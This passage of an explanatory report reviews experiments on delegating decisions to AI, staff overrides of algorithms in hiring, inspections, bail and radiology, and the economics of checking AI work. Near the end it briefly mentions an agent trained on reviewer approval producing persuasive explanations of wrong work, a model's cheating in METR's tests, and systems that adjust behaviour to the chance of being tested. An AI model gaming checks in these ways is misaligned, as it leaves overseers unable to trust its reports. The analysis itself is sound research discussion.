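The AI's lead over a person was about 5 points in the hypothetical choice and 14 in the real one. A survey that asked people to imagine the decision would have underestimated their willingness to use an AI and overestimated their willingness to use a person. Most people kept the decision in both versions, so the result shows only that AI is more attractive than a human stranger.

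Hüholt and Szech also asked participants to rate how well an AI could make such decisions. On a five-point scale, people who could delegate to an AI rated it 2.81 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. People who could delegate to a human rated the AI 2.47 in both cases. The researchers had assigned the groups at random, so they suggest that people raised their opinion of the AI to justify passing it an uncomfortable decision. The difference is small, but it makes beliefs about an AI harder to separate from preferences about who decides. If wanting to delegate can raise people's opinion of an AI, wanting to decide might lower it, and people who say an AI isn't good enough may be justifying a choice they had already made.

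Whether a human or an algorithm decides may matter less to people than how much control they keep and how good the result is. In three experiments with 841 people, Schaap and colleagues described human and algorithmic decision-makers for financial and romantic matters, and varied how much say the user kept and how good the outcome would be. They found only limited evidence of a default aversion to algorithms. People cared about both control and results, but the weight they gave to each differed between the two settings. Participants compared the options side by side, which makes a difference in results easier to notice than in ordinary life, where a person usually sees only one system and what they must give up to use it.

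*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) kept the advisers the same and changed what they were allowed to do. Each of the 121 participants had three AI advisers, built from their answers to a questionnaire about values. Participants rejected all three in 12 per cent of choices when they imagined consulting one on a new task, and in 38 per cent when they imagined letting one act for them, although one adviser in each set shared both their preferred decision and their reasons for it. Their opinion of the advisers had presumably not changed between the questions. The increase could reflect a wish to decide or simply caution, since a user can ignore bad advice but may be unable to undo a bad action.

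### A right to overrule

If people hold back because they want to decide, a right to overrule the system should make them more willing to adopt it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, where 300 people played firms competing on price. Two firms sold the same product to 60 computerised customers, who would pay up to 4 and bought from the cheaper firm. If both firms charged 4, they shared the market and earned 120 each per round. If one charged 3 instead, it earned 180 in that round and its rival earned nothing.

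Some participants could use a pricing algorithm that had learned to keep prices high. It started at 4, charged 1 for a round if the other firm undercut it, and then returned to 4 if both had charged 1. A firm that undercut it earned 180 and then 30, less than the 120 it would otherwise have earned in each of those two rounds. Participants had practised against the algorithm and seen figures on its past performance. One group could hand over all pricing for a whole game of many rounds. Another could adopt the algorithm but change its price in any round, and a third had no algorithm.

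| | No algorithm | Full handover | Override allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adoption over five games | | 53% | 82% |
| Average market price, first game | 2.52 | 3.16 | 2.09 |
| Average market price, fifth game | 3.12 | 2.72 | 2.22 |

Adoption in individual games ranged from 45 to 86 per cent, and letting participants overrule the algorithm raised it by 29 percentage points on average. That gap probably overstates how much people value control. Participants who could overrule the algorithm had no reason to refuse it, even if they planned to ignore most of its prices. Full handover meant giving up their own strategy, and a participant might have declined because she hoped to undercut her rival. The experiment also didn't offer a human pricing manager as an alternative, so it can't show whether anyone disliked the algorithm because it was an algorithm.

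Adoption fell with experience, by about 5 points per game under full handover and 2 points with an override. The algorithm reliably kept prices at 4 only when both firms handed over completely, and after the first game that happened in only about a quarter of the full-handover markets. In the others, people undercut it. Participants with an override often followed the algorithm down to low prices for a round but did not follow it back up. By the last game, participants with no algorithm had learned to keep prices higher than either of the other groups did. Falling adoption may therefore have been a reasonable response to disappointing results, and the high adoption rate with an override was a poor measure of how closely people followed the algorithm.

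### What better information changes

If people hold back mostly because they think AI performs badly, good news about its performance should make them delegate more. A survey experiment on founders of technology start-ups tested this. Under its registered plan, *The Hiring at Top Startups Study (2025)* (Colaiacovo, 2025), founders would estimate the share of customer service inquiries that generative AI could handle at least as well as a skilled human. They would also say how likely they would be, in 18 months, to give an inquiry to a human, a human working with AI, or AI alone. The survey would then show each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI, both true and assigned at random, and let them revise their answers.

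Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning reported the results in a 2026 working paper, *Delegating to AI*. According to a summary by the blogger Buteau, 199 founders took part. The optimistic information raised their estimate of AI's performance by about 5 percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4 points, compared with the pessimistic information.

If the information worked only by changing beliefs, each extra point of belief raised willingness to delegate by about 0.8 points, which is a strong effect. But Buteau also reports that beliefs explained only a minority of the differences between founders. Both can be true. Suppose two founders each think AI could handle half of their inquiries, but one is 20 per cent likely to delegate and the other 70 per cent. Information that raises both beliefs by 5 points would raise their likelihood of delegating to 24 and 74 per cent,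 leaving the 50-point gap between them unchanged.

That gap could come from a wish to keep control, but a founder may also worry about her customers' reactions or who will deal with mistakes. On average, founders gave a 74 per cent chance of using a human with AI, compared with 42 per cent for a human alone and 39 per cent for AI alone. They rated each option separately, so the figures don't add up to 100. These are statements about the future, and founders who had just read good news may have felt they ought to sound more enthusiastic. The sample was also less than half the target of 500, so the ratio of 0.8 is only a rough guide.

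### When the money is real savings

Participants in the pricing experiment took home less than €19 on average, while robo-advisers handle much larger sums. These services choose a client's investments based on her goals and how much risk she can accept, then adjust them automatically. If she expects savings of £50,000 to grow by 5 per cent a year, a control premium of half the expected winnings, as in the experiment with shapes, would be about £1,250 a year. It seems unlikely that many people would knowingly pay that to pick their own funds. But people may care more about controlling their life savings than about choosing between two shapes, so it isn't clear which way the laboratory results are biased.

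The amount of money clients entrust to robo-advisers doesn't show whether distrust or a wish to decide holds them back, because their decision combines several factors that an experiment can separate. Suppose a robo-adviser charges 0.25 per cent a year and a human adviser charges 1 per cent. A client with £50,000 saves £375 a year by choosing the software, so she might choose it even if she would prefer a person at equal prices. Someone who manages her own investments may want control, or may just not want to pay even the robo-adviser's £125 fee. A client who can withdraw her money at any time has also kept the right to take back control, which puts her somewhere between full handover and an override. A firm could learn more by offering everyone the same portfolio at the same fee, telling a random half that software manages it and the other half that a person does, and comparing the deposits.

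Delegation can also change how other people behave. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a game in which lenders could make a loan themselves or delegate the decision. Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a person, as in most of the other recent experiments. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, and even less likely when the delegate was an algorithm, because they felt the lender had made little effort. A lender who expected this would have a good reason to decide personally, even if she trusted the algorithm completely and took no pleasure in deciding.

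### Does explaining the system help?

Roy, Nazari Tehrani and Rasoolimanesh surveyed 421 Australian travellers about planning trips with generative AI. Travellers who saw the AI as reliable, and its provider as accountable, were more willing to delegate. Those who saw it as more transparent were less willing, whether the AI was only to design a plan or to make the final decision. Companies and regulators often assume that transparency makes people more willing to use a system, but the researchers suggest that people use AI to avoid the work of comparing options, and that reading a long explanation brings back some of that work.

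This is a plausible explanation of a correlation, but the survey can't confirm it, because nobody varied how much the AI explained. Cautious people may read more of the explanations. Suppose that 50 travellers are cautious and 50 are relaxed, and that 40 of the cautious ones and 10 of the relaxed ones read how the system works. If 20 per cent of cautious travellers and 60 per cent of relaxed ones would delegate, whatever they had read, then 28 per cent of the readers would delegate, compared with 52 per cent of the others. Transparency would appear to put people off even though it had no effect. Some travellers may also have noticed an AI's explanations only after it gave them a bad recommendation.

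Researchers can rule this out by choosing who sees the explanation. In their third study, Candrian and Scherer found that showing how the delegate worked increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This doesn't show that explanations make people either more or less willing to delegate to AI. Perhaps explaining how a human delegate worked reassured people about that person's motives, which they worried about less with software.

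Park and colleagues built AI advisers for each participant and varied the reasons the advisers gave. When choosing which one to ask about a dilemma, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, doing so in 40 per cent of cases. For new tasks, that preference weakened, and participants moved towards the adviser that also agreed with their decisions. Good reasons seem to make people more willing to consult an AI, but they did not persuade people to let it act.

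Information about how well a system performs may matter more than an explanation of how it works. The founders changed their answers after reading about performance, and people in the pricing experiment adopted the algorithm less as they saw its results. An explanation can be good even if it leads people to delegate less. Roy and colleagues note that the Australian government warns on its travel advice site about AI tools that give outdated timetables, wrong visa rules and hotels that have closed. If a traveller learns this from the tool itself and decides to book her own train, the tool's transparency has helped her.

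## What happens when staff may overrule a decision-support system?

Travellers can usually decide whether to use an AI at all, but employees often can't, because their employer chooses the system and decides whether they have to follow it. Many employers let staff overrule the system because staff may have information that it lacks.

Suppose a system at a car parts chain forecasts that a shop will sell 100 sets of brake pads. The merchant in charge of the product knows that a garage is about to open next door, so she raises the forecast to 120. If the shop sells 130, she has cut the error from 30 to 10. If she had raised the forecast to 180, the error would have grown to 50, even though she was right that the garage would increase sales.

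### How good does an override have to be?

Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested changes like these at a chain of spare parts shops. Their web appendix works out when such changes make forecasts more accurate. Let *ε* be the system's error, meaning its forecast minus actual sales, and let *η* be the merchant's change to the forecast. Leaving aside any general tendency to forecast too high or too low, the variance of the error after her change is

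var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

The middle term is the noise that her changes add. The last term is negative if she tends to raise forecasts that were too low and cut those that were too high. Her changes improve accuracy only if cov(*ε*, *η*) is below −½ var(*η*). For every 10 units by which she changes a forecast, it must on average have needed a change of more than 5 units in the same direction. A merchant with useful information can fail this test by overreacting to it.

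The merchants in the experiment easily passed the test. The variance of their changes was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so about 8.7 of every 10 units they changed were warranted.

Staff may also want something different from what their employer wants. A merchant who dreads empty shelves may raise forecasts whether or not the system's are too low. But an override can also make a prediction worse and the decision better if the system ignores something the employer cares about, such as how far an inspector has to drive. A fair test therefore has to measure the result the employer wants. It may also detect the effect Athey and colleagues described, where people search harder when they have the final say.

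### Why the obvious comparison misleads

A company might try to judge overrides by comparing them with the cases where staff followed the system. Suppose a hiring manager sometimes rejects the applicant whom a test ranks first and hires someone else. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Case | Who gets the job | Average time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Manager agrees with the test | Their shared choice | 120 days |
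| Manager disagrees | The manager's choice | 100 days |
| Manager disagrees | The test's choice | 90 days |

Overrides lengthen hires' stays by 10 days, but they appear to shorten them by 20 because the company's records contain only the first two rows. The manager overrode the test when its top applicant seemed weak, perhaps because she mentioned in the interview that she was about to move away. The cases he overrode were therefore worse to begin with, and nobody saw how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. With different numbers in the third row, overrides could shorten stays and the records would be the same.

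Random assignment can fill in that row. If the company tosses a coin to decide whose choice to follow whenever the manager and the test disagree, the two groups of cases will be alike on average, so the difference in their results estimates the effect of the override. The company could also randomise which managers may overrule the test. The comparison would then include any effect that being allowed to overrule has on how carefully managers interview people, but a precise estimate would require many managers.

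Few field studies have randomised either. The systems in the studies below all predate 2025, and most are much simpler than current AI models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to newer systems.

### Hiring against a test score

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 companies that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The companies introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. They encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. The typical worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training, so the companies cared a good deal about how long people stayed. Because the test was not randomly assigned, Hoffman and colleagues compared offices that introduced it at different times. They estimated that it lengthened the average stay by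 about 25 per cent.

They then counted an exception for each higher-rated applicant who went without a job when a manager hired a lower-rated one. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. That makes four exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired ahead of four greens. Hiring both reds would have made 16, the most possible, so the manager's exception rate is 25 per cent. The average in the study was 22 per cent.

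Among managers in the same office with similar applicants, those whose rate of overruling the test was one standard deviation higher had recruits whose stays were about 6 per cent shorter. This suggests that managers did not overrule the test only when they knew better, because then those who did so more often should have ended up with better recruits.

This avoids comparing overrides with accepted recommendations, but the records didn't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined an offer would therefore appear to have made an exception. The pattern held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of green applicants.

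As a partial substitute for the missing row in the table, they also looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but the same company hired later. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Where the companies measured output per hour, recruits of managers who made many exceptions were no more productive, so the managers don't seem to have accepted shorter stays in exchange for faster work.

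The study is good evidence that managers often overruled the test because of bias or error. It is weaker evidence for removing their discretion, since some may have had valuable information, and others might have put less effort into interviews that no longer affected hiring. These managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes.

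### Inspectors who preferred their own lists

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem in restaurant inspections in a large American city. An earlier draft (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail, though some of its figures may differ from the published ones.

For about eight weeks in 2016, inspectors ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city added the restaurants ranked highest by two algorithms. One used the average number of past violations, and the other also used reviews and other data from Yelp in a more complex model. The city shuffled the combined list and asked inspectors to work down it. The city told them that data had helped to choose the additional restaurants, but didn't mention an algorithm.

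The city gave minor violations 1 point, critical ones 2 and those most likely to cause illness 5. The table compares restaurants that were in only one method's top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant highly | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average score when inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm | 97 | 29% | About 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm | 108 | 27% | About 11.8 |

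The simple algorithm did nearly as well as the complex one, although the sample was too small to rule out a large difference. Inspectors were about half as likely to visit either algorithm's choices as their own. If they had made the same number of visits but inspected an equal share of each group, they would have moved about 36 visits to the algorithms' choices and found roughly 10 per cent more violations, measured by score.

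That calculation assumes that the restaurants inspectors skipped were as bad as the ones they visited, which is unknown because nobody inspected the skipped ones. Inspectors may have picked out the dirtiest of the algorithms' suggestions. If so, following the list more closely would have gained less. Glaeser and colleagues found no sign that inspectors had chosen the algorithms' higher-ranked suggestions, which is mild support for the assumption.

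Inspectors most often said they departed from the algorithms' lists because the lists ignored distance. But an uninspected restaurant on the lists was frequently closer than the one they drove to next. They also weren't noticeably better than the algorithms at reaching overdue, popular or especially dangerous restaurants. They did favour older businesses. The restaurants they chose had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' choices. Inspectors may have been following rules of thumb that worked reasonably well before they had anything better.

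Cities still have reasonable grounds for letting inspectors use their discretion. Past violation scores partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was, and restaurants could learn to exploit a predictable inspection list. A manager in another city pointed out that an inspector knows to visit restaurants near a baseball stadium before the season starts. Kim and colleagues interviewed officials in 55 departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

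### Overruling the answer or correcting the forecast

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose software recommended removing certain products from certain shops. Merchants could overrule the software and keep the products on the shelves. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15 per cent of the shops and the merchant in the rest.

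Overall, the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A new product has a short sales history, so the software has little data to use, and a merchant who talks to suppliers may well know more. For a part that has sold slowly for ten years, she probably has no extra information and overrides the software because she is reluctant to give up on the part.

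The later experiment by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele gave the opposite overall result. It covered over 17,000 products and 24 merchants, who could change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm to determine which shops should stock each product. Profitability was 4.92 per cent higher than when the company used the forecasts unchanged.

The effect of the merchants' changes again varied widely between products. The tenth of products with the highest margins accounted for about two thirds of the gain, and the top fifth for nearly all of it. For products between the 10th and 40th percentiles, the changes reduced profits. The average squared forecast error fell by about 60 per cent for growing products but hardly changed for established ones. The company could have kept nearly all the benefit by asking its merchants to review only a fifth of the products.

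The two experiments suggest that letting staff correct a calculation's inputs may be better than letting them replace its answer. A merchant who knows about the new garage can add that fact to the forecast and leave the software to weigh it against storage costs and margins. But nobody has compared the two arrangements directly, and the experiments also covered different decisions. Other evidence suggests a more modest benefit from adjusting forecasts. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products.

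In pricing, a system's designers can also anticipate what staff will do and adjust its recommendations accordingly. Suppose a hotel room costs €100 and the software calculates that €110 would be best, but the manager doesn't bother with changes of less than €15. She would ignore a recommendation of €110 but act on one of €115, which would leave the price €5 too high instead of €10 too low. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, reports evidence of this problem in hotel pricing data. In the paper's model, the effort of changing prices leads the software to bias its recommendations, and the hotel ends up with worse prices than full automation would set. If recommendations are biased in this way, a study that treats them as the software's best estimates will misjudge both the manager and the software.

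Staff can also leave a new power unused. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers did not use this authority for two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca found in *Believing in Analytics* (2023) that managers at the fashion chain Zara followed recommended clearance prices more closely once the company showed them revenue figures with a reference point. Both cases suggest that how a company presents a choice affects how staff use their discretion, apart from what they know.

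### Who should get the difficult cases?

Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested what it would lose by assigning cases without its managers' judgement. The agency prosecutes companies that break environmental rules, and its cases expire if analysts take too long. Team managers traditionally assigned the cases to analysts. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm that assigned them based on each case's complexity and urgency and each analyst's available time. The algorithm was a hand-written optimisation program and did not use machine learning.

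Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) report results for 95 analysts and 1,405 cases in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*. The agency randomly assigned analysts to receive either the algorithm's lists or cases from a manager. Separately, it showed suggested completion dates on a random selection of cases.

| Change | Effect on the share of cases finished by the end of the year |
|---|---|
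| Algorithm assigns the cases instead of a manager | −5 percentage points |
| Case shows a suggested completion date | +4 percentage points |

About 40 per cent of all cases finished on time, so a change of 5 percentage points is substantial, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Both effects are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and only after adjusting for differences between analysts and cases. The researchers detected no effect on fines or appeals.

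The managers seem to have gained their advantage by matching cases to analysts' experience. When managers assigned the cases, those given to experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than those given to less experienced ones. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. Most of the delay also appeared to come from complex cases, although a separate check found no significant difference in delay between complex and simple cases.

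Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute this to knowledge that administrative data can't easily capture, such as who writes well under pressure. Some of that knowledge may be hard to capture, but the agency's records did include years of experience. A revised algorithm could have sent complex cases to experienced analysts and perhaps recovered part of the loss. The managers may also have done unusually well because the experiment left them fewer analysts than usual to think about.

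The experiment compared managers with an algorithm they couldn't correct, so it doesn't measure the effect of overrides. A manager who could swap a few cases on the algorithm's list might have done better than a manager or the algorithm alone. The suggested dates are closer to ordinary decision support, since analysts could ignore them. They raised timely completion by about 5 points among analysts whose managers had assigned their cases, and by less than 1 point among those whose cases the algorithm had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León take this as a sign that automation works best when it supports human judgement, but the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant.

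### A few judges do better than the algorithm

Bail is an especially clear example of the problem of unseen outcomes. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge or the algorithm was right, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date.

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which helps researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 80, and 12 of them miss court or commit another crime. The lenient judge releases 90, and 16 of them do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the extra ten defendants account for four of the failures. Their failure rate is 40 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the rest, and researchers can use it to estimate the risk posed by some of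 the defendants the strict judge detained.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

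A court that looked only at the average would conclude that overrides do harm. It might then abolish them and lose the good ones its best judges make. It could instead let only judges with good records overrule the system. But the court would need many cases to tell skill from luck, and it would have to explain to defendants why only some of them got a judge who could overrule the system.

A judge may also disagree with an algorithm without disputing its prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Young defendants tend to have high scores because young people reoffend more often, and judges were often more lenient with them than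 the scores suggested. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old can be lenient without misjudging the risk. Whether such an override is a mistake depends on what sentences are for, and no one can determine that from reoffending data.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Radiologists often have information that an image-reading system lacks, such as the patient's medical history. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well professional radiologists combine this information with an AI's prediction by varying whether they saw the history and the prediction. The history improved their diagnoses, but the prediction did not do so consistently.

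The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence when it came largely from the same image. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having a disease, or odds of 1 to 9, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies those odds by six. The odds become 6 to 9, or a 40 per cent chance. If the AI has flagged only that shadow, its warning adds no information. A radiologist who treats the warning as independent evidence multiplies by six again and wrongly reaches odds of 36 to 9, or an 80 per cent chance.

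Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work on it together. Yu, Moehring and colleagues reported in 2024 that, among 140 radiologists and across 15 kinds of chest X-ray diagnosis, years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict whose accuracy the AI would improve.

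In MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial, software rated each scan's risk and sent most scans to one radiologist instead of the usual two. High-risk scans still went to two, and radiologists made the final decisions. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that, among more than 105,000 women, the AI group had 29 per cent more cancers detected than the group screened the usual way, with 44 per cent fewer readings by radiologists. Because the trial compared two entire screening methods, its results don't show whether overruling the software led to good or bad outcomes, or how closely radiologists checked it.

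### When a recommendation makes disagreement risky

McLaughlin and Spiess argue in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) that a recommendation can change what the decision-maker cares about, as well as provide information. The studies so far treat it only as information that people use well or badly.

Suppose a judge considers it three times as bad to release someone who commits a crime as to detain someone who wouldn't have. She should then detain a defendant if the risk is above 25 per cent. After reading his file and a high-risk warning from an algorithm, she puts the risk at 20 per cent, so she ought to release him. But if he does commit a crime, the newspapers will report that she ignored a warning. If she minds that blame as much as the crime itself, a bad release becomes six times as bad for her as a needless detention. Her threshold drops to about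 14 per cent, so she detains him. The prospect of blame changed her decision, since her estimate of the risk already took the warning into account.

McLaughlin and Spiess mention two reasons staff may feel pressure to follow a recommendation. An institution may audit people who depart from it, or people may treat it as a reference point and feel a bad result more keenly after departing from it. In the paper's model, the person then follows the recommendation too closely and fails to use some of her own information. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that staff find a system convincing.

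One proposed remedy is to withhold the recommendation in some cases. If the algorithm gave no warning when its prediction was uncertain, the judge would have no recommendation to defy and would apply her usual threshold. She would also lose any information the warning contained, so this makes sense mainly where her own knowledge is good and the algorithm's information is poor.

Pressure to comply isn't always harmful. The hiring managers overruled their test too readily, and having to justify each exception in writing might have discouraged poorly founded ones. But the same rule could push a nervous judge further towards detention. An employer needs to know which way its staff tend to err before it makes overrides harder.

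### Where discretion helped

The results vary too much to support a general rule on whether staff should be able to overrule a system. All the systems in the table date from before 2025.

| Setting | Effect of discretion | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring for service jobs | Hurt: managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner (not randomised) | Managers rarely supervised the people they hired |
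| Restaurant inspections | Probably hurt: inspectors skipped many of the worst restaurants | Inspectors relied on old rules of thumb |
| Removing car parts from shops | Hurt: profitability fell by 5.77%, though it rose for growing products | Merchants knew more than the software only about newer products |
| Changing forecasts for spare parts | Helped: profitability rose by 4.92%, mostly on high-margin products | Merchants corrected one input and left the rest to the algorithm |
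| Assigning legal cases in Peru | Probably helped: 5 points more cases finished on time | Managers matched complex cases to experienced analysts |
| Bail | Varied: about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm | Those judges used relevant information that it lacked |
| Sentencing in Virginia | Depends on the aim: judges spared young defendants | Judges weighed blame as well as risk |
| Chest X-rays | Varied between radiologists and cases | Radiologists combined the AI's evidence badly with their own |

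Discretion tended to help where staff had specific information that the system lacked, such as a product's prospects or a colleague's skill. The inspectors had long experience, but that was not enough. Feedback probably also matters. A merchant sees within months whether a product sold, whereas a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done. These explanations come from comparing very different workplaces, and hardly any study isolated them from other differences between the settings, except for the life cycle of products.

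An employer can often get a better answer from its own cases. The car parts retailer followed its software instead of its merchants' overrides in 15 per cent of shops, which was enough to measure what the overrides cost and to find the products where they helped. Doing the same with bail or cancer diagnosis would mean deliberately ignoring a professional's judgement about a person, so courts and hospitals will have to rely more on indirect methods, such as comparing judges who receive similar cases.

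## How well do people check the systems they rely on?

A judge or merchant can overrule a mistaken recommendation only if she notices the mistake, and checking for mistakes takes time. When a system is usually right, most checks find no mistakes, so it is sensible to leave some of its work unchecked. This makes it hard for an observer to tell whether someone who skips checks is being sensible or careless.

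### When a check pays for itself

Take a firm whose AI agent issues refunds. With invented numbers, a wrong refund costs the firm $50, and an employee who looks at a refund before it goes out has an 80 per cent chance of catching a mistake. Looking costs 30 cents of her time. The check pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × loss > cost of the check

If 2 per cent of refunds are wrong and each mistake costs $50, a check that catches 80 per cent of mistakes saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80 per refund, well above its cost of 30 cents. If only 0.2 per cent are wrong, the check saves 8 cents, so the firm should stop checking. Over 10,000 refunds, it would then lose $1,000 to 20 mistakes, but checking every refund would cost $3,000 and save only $800.

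The two sides are equal at an error rate of 0.75 per cent. Near that point, a better agent can mean more mistakes:

| Error rate | Value of a check | Cheapest policy | Wrong refunds sent per 10,000 | Firm's average cost per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.80 | Check | 40 | $0.50 |
| 0.8% | $0.32 | Check | 16 | $0.38 |
| 0.7% | $0.28 | Don't check | 70 | $0.35 |
| 0.2% | $0.08 | Don't check | 20 | $0.10 |

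When the error rate falls from 0.8 to 0.7 per cent, the employee stops checking and more than four times as many wrong refunds go out. The firm is still better off by 3 cents per refund, but its customers may not be better off if the $50 figure leaves out some of their losses.

The firm can check only the refunds most likely to be wrong. Suppose software can pick out a tenth of the refunds that contains half of the mistakes. If the overall error rate is 0.2 per cent, the rate in that tenth is 1 per cent, so a check there is worth 40 cents, which is more than it costs. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payments under an American food benefit programme, proposes a similar review, in which a language model reads each case file and points staff to specific problems. Like this example, it assumes that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they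 review, though people in experiments have sometimes done much worse.

The firm also needs to know the error rate. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.75 per cent, the firm needs to make about 400 checks in a row without finding a mistake, or nearly 500 if its reviewer catches only 80 per cent of mistakes.

For longer pieces of work, the reviewer must also decide how long to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a preprint by an independent researcher, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains a mistake, a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − exp(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find. In Lijo's example *κ* is 5 minutes, and a mistake costs 10 minutes to repair if she finds it and 600 minutes if she doesn't. The formulas then give:

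| Drafts with a mistake | Best checking time | Mistakes found | Drafts that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

Until the AI is good enough to leave unchecked, improving it saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Making mistakes easier to find does improve accuracy. If links to sources halved *κ*, the share of drafts sent out with mistakes would fall to 0.42 per cent.

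Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A reviewer who thinks that 2 per cent of drafts contain a mistake, when 20 per cent do, will check each draft for 4.3 minutes, and 8.5 per cent of drafts will go out with a mistake. She appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but once someone has dealt with the extra mistakes, the result is a loss of 33 minutes a draft. If she had instead overestimated the AI's error rate tenfold, the unnecessary checking would have wasted about 7 minutes a draft.

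### Deterring people and catching mistakes

Checks on people also work by deterrence. Suppose an employee could add $20 to an expense claim, and his firm examines one claim in ten and fines cheats $300. He would lose $30 in fines on average, more than the $20 he would gain, so he doesn't cheat, and even the claims the firm never examines are honest. By contrast, checking one in ten of the AI agent's refunds catches 8 per cent of the wrong ones and has no effect on the other 92 per cent.

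The agent's error rate changes only if somebody uses what the checks reveal. The firm can rewrite the agent's instructions or stop it from handling a certain kind of refund, and the vendor can include the mistakes in the next round of training. (A correction may also affect the rest of the same session, because the model reads it, but it won't affect another copy.)

Training an agent on the results of checks can also reward bad work. If the reward depends on a reviewer's approval, training favours whatever gets approved, whether that is a correct refund or a persuasive explanation of a wrong one. As with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, passing the check would not mean that the agent had done the work properly.

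Checking can still deter a system that adjusts its behaviour to the chance of a test, as in the model by Chen and colleagues. It can also deter the vendor, which risks losing customers if they find too many mistakes.

### A better AI and a less careful recruiter

Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying too much on an automated aid. It includes following a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. To measure it, researchers need tasks where they know the right answer.

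In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave such a task to 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. The applicants' details came from an OECD dataset that included measures of their mathematical skill. Dell'Acqua asked recruiters to judge only that skill so that he could score every decision. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and told them which.

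Recruiters with a higher-quality AI judged applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. Those with the lower-quality AI spent more time on each application, were less likely to select the AI's choice automatically, and got better at working with it over time.

Dell'Acqua's explanation resembles the checking rule. Suppose a recruiter can always find the right answer by investigating, but the effort matters to her a fifth as much as being right. She then investigates only when the AI's risk of a mistake is above 20 per cent. If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, she investigates every applicant and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, she follows it without investigating, and her accuracy drops from 100 to 85 per cent. She is better off because she has saved the effort, but an employer who cares only about accuracy is worse off, as in the model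 by Athey, Bryan and Gans.

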